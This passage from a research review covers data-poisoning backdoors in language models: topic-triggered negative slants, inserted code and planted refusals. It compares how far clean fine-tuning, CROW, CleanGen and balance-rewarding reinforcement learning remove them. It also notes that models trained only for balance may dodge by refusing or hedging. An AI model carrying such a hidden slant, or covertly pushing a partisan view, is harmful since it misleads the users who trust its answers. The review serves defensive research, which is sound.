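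| Llama 2 7B | Average of five | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | Single word | 74.5% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | Topic | 81.7% | 51.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | Average of five | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Single word | 92.3% | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Topic | 72.7% | 20.1% | 0.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Average of five | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |

Clean fine-tuning weakened most of the backdoors, but by very different amounts. For the topic trigger, retention was about 63% in Llama 2 13B and 27% in Mistral. These figures use as a baseline the rates of just over 1% that Li and colleagues report for unpoisoned models. The effect disappeared in Llama 2 7B, where it was small to begin with. The single-word backdoor in Mistral became slightly stronger.

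A random sample of 100 Alpaca examples is unlikely to contain much about any particular topic, so most of the weakening must have come from training on other subjects.

Code injection faded more consistently. Min and colleagues trained two versions of CodeLlama, a programming model, to insert a line into Python programs when a hidden trigger was present. The same clean fine-tuning cut the success rate from 63.4% to 3.1% in the smaller version and from 73.0% to 9.9% in the larger one. Planted refusals lasted better, with their average success rate over the five triggers falling from 90% to 63% in Llama 2 13B and from 85% to 78% in Mistral.

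### How blunt the planted sentiment was

Li and colleagues, much like Yan and colleagues, define sentiment steering as changing the sentiment of open-ended text towards a topic such as OpenAI. But the behaviour planted in these models was probably much cruder than a subtle slant.

Min and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade poisoned versions of Llama 2 7B out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of general questions. The sentiment-steered versions averaged 2.5, and those poisoned to refuse averaged 4.4. After clean fine-tuning, the sentiment-steered versions averaged 5.3. By contrast, the slanted models that Yan and colleagues trained answered general questions about as well as a clean model. A poison that damages answers to ordinary questions may be closer to a fixed hostile reply than to a skewed account of a subject.

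If so, these results are weak evidence about the Biden poison, because nearly any clean answer gives the model an alternative to a stock insult, but not to mild criticism of one politician's policies.

### Smoothing the model's internal activity

CROW relies on a pattern that Min and colleagues saw inside poisoned models. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. The hidden state changes gradually between layers on ordinary text, but a trigger in a poisoned model causes abrupt changes. The researchers illustrate this with the single-word backdoor.

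CROW fine-tunes the model to make those changes smaller. If h(t, l) is the hidden state for token t after layer l, the method measures

inconsistency = average over tokens and layers of [1 − cos(h(t, l), h(t, l−1))]

The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction, so a perfectly smooth model would score zero. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method imitates one by nudging the numbers that represent the input in whatever direction increases the inconsistency most. Training then minimizes

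loss = ordinary training loss + α × inconsistency on the nudged input

The ordinary loss comes from 100 clean Alpaca examples, and α controls the weight on smoothness. Fine-tuning takes less than four minutes on one high-end GPU.

CROW reduced the average success rate of sentiment steering to about 2% or less in all three models. The treated models were more helpful than the poisoned ones but less helpful than models that were simply fine-tuned on clean data. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the average MT-Bench score was 3.8 after CROW and 5.3 after plain fine-tuning.

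### CROW against a subtler slant

Das and colleagues tested CROW on virtual prompt injection with the original topics of Biden, OpenAI and abortion. Their attacker controlled the whole training run, so the poison could make up from 5% to 100% of the training data. GPT-4 wrote the poisoned answers, and the target model was Llama 2 7B Chat.

GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the ratings were divided by 10. This measures both how strong the slant is and how often it appears. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13. The table averages the results for negative bias over the three topics and four poisoning rates. In the second row, the attacker added the slanted answer to the end of a normal one.

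| Poison | Before | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Virtual prompt, normal answer first | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| SFT on the model's own slanted answers | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| DPO favouring slanted answers | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Das and colleagues conclude in their abstract that both defences can mitigate these backdoors. CROW did mitigate the poisons in the last two rows, but it did almost nothing against virtual prompt injection on average, as they acknowledge later in the paper. The averages also combine very different results. When the normal answer came first, CROW reduced the slant on abortion from 0.49 to 0.21 but increased the slant against Biden from 0.49 to 0.58.

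The runs with 5% poison are closest to what an outsider might achieve, though 5% is still five times the main rate that Yan and colleagues used. With the ordinary virtual prompt, the score for Biden fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the score for OpenAI from 0.51 to 0.40. Measured against the unpoisoned model, about 84% of the effect remained for Biden and about 71% for OpenAI.

CROW includes fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, so these results are also relevant to ordinary later training. They suggest that a short round of clean SFT can leave most of a topic-based slant in place, even with an added penalty meant to remove backdoors.

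The initial strength of a slant doesn't explain whether it survived. When all the training data was poisoned against OpenAI, SFT on the model's own slanted answers produced a score of 0.58, and CROW lowered it to 0.10. The virtual prompt produced a weaker slant of 0.49, which rose to 0.58 after CROW. The attacks differed in who wrote the answers and in the training settings, and either could explain the different results. Answers written by GPT-4 may have changed the model in ways that are harder to undo than answers in its own style.

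Min and colleagues had reported a success rate below 1% for virtual prompt injection after CROW. Das and colleagues used the same name for an attack that probably planted quite different behaviour, and they used much more poison. A topic may also lack the abrupt change between layers that CROW targets. A question about Biden is an ordinary input that any model represents in detail, so a poisoned model might reach a negative answer without such a change. Nobody has tested both attacks under the same conditions to see which of these differences matters.

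CROW considerably lowered MMLU scores in these experiments. Llama 2 7B normally scored 0.46, where guessing would give 0.25. After CROW, models with negative virtual-prompt poisons averaged 0.40, or 0.33 when the normal answer came first. The second group lost more than half of its advantage over guessing and kept most of its slant.

### Checking each word against a clean model

CleanGen, the other defence that Das and colleagues tested, works during generation and does not change the poisoned model's weights. It compares the probability that the poisoned model gives each token with the probability that a clean reference model gives it. If the poisoned model's probability is suspiciously high, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice.

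This brought all four negative slants in the table back to between 0.13 and 0.14, and MMLU scores stayed at about 0.46. The developer has to keep two models in memory, which Das and colleagues say doubles the computational overhead.

In the test, CleanGen used an ideal reference, the same Llama model before it was poisoned. A developer with that copy could use it instead of the poisoned model, unless the poisoned training also added something worth keeping. A reference model trained on the same public dataset as the poisoned model might share its bias, leaving CleanGen little to correct.

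CleanGen hides the poison without removing it. The original slant is still present when someone runs the model without the reference model or trains another model from its weights.

These results describe a harsher setting than that of Yan and colleagues, who studied attacks by an outsider. The main experiments also used only one, fairly old model, and another language model judged negativity.

### Rewarding balanced answers

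A developer can also make balance the goal of training. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used reinforcement learning to reduce political slant in Qwen3 14B. Their method, Political Consistency Training, deliberately supplies opposing data.

They assume that bias shows up as unequal treatment of comparable subjects. To test a model, they take 50 pairs, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and ask it to argue for and against each side. *Sentiment consistency* measures whether the tone and framing are the same for both. A judge compares the two answers using a list of 38 techniques, such as choosing only favourable facts or adding caveats to just one side. *Helpfulness consistency* measures whether each answer does what the user asked.

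The training uses a separate reward for each goal, with about 500 prompts for each. For the sentiment reward, Phan and colleagues first had a model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. A judge then places the trained model's answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between these two examples, and an answer at the midpoint earns the most. The judge also scores helpfulness, and the two are multiplied:

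sentiment reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

The balance and helpfulness scores are multiplied, so a perfectly balanced but useless answer scores zero. For the other 500 prompts, a judge scores only helpfulness, on a scale from refusal or heavy hedging to a direct and thoughtful answer.

Phan and colleagues argue that rewarding only consistent sentiment or only helpfulness is not enough. A model trained only for consistent sentiment can avoid bias by refusing, hedging or giving a bland overview of both sides. If it is trained only for helpfulness, it can adopt whatever position the user requests but still write more skilfully or misleadingly for one side than the other. Using both rewards favours answers that are useful and even in tone.

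The table shows the results, and higher scores are better. *Even-handedness* is a separate public test that checks whether a model helps equally with opposing political requests, or declines both when neither is acceptable.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
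| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |

The trained model beat every commercial model in the comparison on all three measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training, while GPT-5.5 scored the two consistency tests, so the results on those tests don't simply reflect training against the same judge. The model's sentiment score was still only 61.5%, which means a good deal of uneven treatment remained.

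The effect also extended to questions unlike those in the training. Phan and colleagues estimated how much the model values the lives of people from different groups from its choices between outcomes. Before training, its choices implied a lower value for every non-white group than for white people. After training, the values for all four groups in that test were much closer to equal.

Prompting was less effective here too. Phan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models the company's published instructions for political even-handedness. Sentiment consistency improved, but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

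### Would this remove a planted slant?

Phan and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can reduce political bias when the reward measures it. The bias they studied came from the model's normal training rather than from an attacker. No one has tested whether the method would work as well on the Biden poison, but there are reasons to expect at least some effect.

The method used GRPO, which can reward balance only if some of the model's attempts at a prompt are balanced. That shouldn't be a problem for a poison that works 44.5% of the time. If every attempt had that chance of being slanted, about 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain both slanted and balanced answers. If the poison worked 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups would.

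The judge also measures balance against left-leaning and right-leaning examples written by another model, so a poisoned model can't shift the midpoint by slanting its own answers. But if the left-leaning example is more extreme than the right-leaning one, the midpoint is off-centre, and Phan and colleagues warn that the trained model will inherit the error.

The larger uncertainty is how much the training covers. If the prompts don't mention a politician, the developer would have to rely on balance spreading from other topics, as it did in the test of how the model values lives. A planted slant could be more resistant to that spread, because the attacker's examples teach the model to treat one person differently from everyone else. The prompts and anchors also reflect American politics, and the training covers only single questions, not longer conversations.

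A developer could pair rival companies in the same way. A model poisoned against OpenAI should be harsher when it criticizes OpenAI than when it criticizes DeepMind. Phan and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to any hidden manipulation that a developer can reliably elicit, but their experiments concern politics. The approach fits the McDonald's poison less well, because a mention of McDonald's in an answer about cologne has no opposing side to compare it with. A reward that penalizes irrelevant brand names would be more direct.

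### Slant in models people already use

Developers have begun to publish their own tests of political bias. Phan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation from 2025 that scores individual answers for five kinds of bias. Anthropic researchers created the even-handedness test in the table. These tests are meant to measure a model's general political leanings and could easily miss a poison. A model that writes a subtly negative analysis of Biden's health plan has still helped the user, so it could do well on a test of whether it helps both sides.

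Slant in a commercial chatbot isn't evidence of poisoning, because it can arise without anyone planting it. Phan and colleagues cite *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), in which 18 language models favoured Biden over Trump, more strongly after instruction tuning and RLHF. Phan and colleagues found that leading models' answers to political questions were often indistinguishable from those of a model told to seem neutral while covertly pushing a partisan view.

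Someone outside the company would therefore have trouble identifying a sentiment poison from a model's answers alone. A user of a commercial chatbot has no clean copy to compare it with, and the slant could come from the pretraining data, the people who judged its answers, a deliberate choice by the developer or an attacker. An investigator would need the training data, or at least versions of the model from before and after the suspect training stage. An unexplained link or an invented brand name would be easier to trace, because a clean model is unlikely to produce one.
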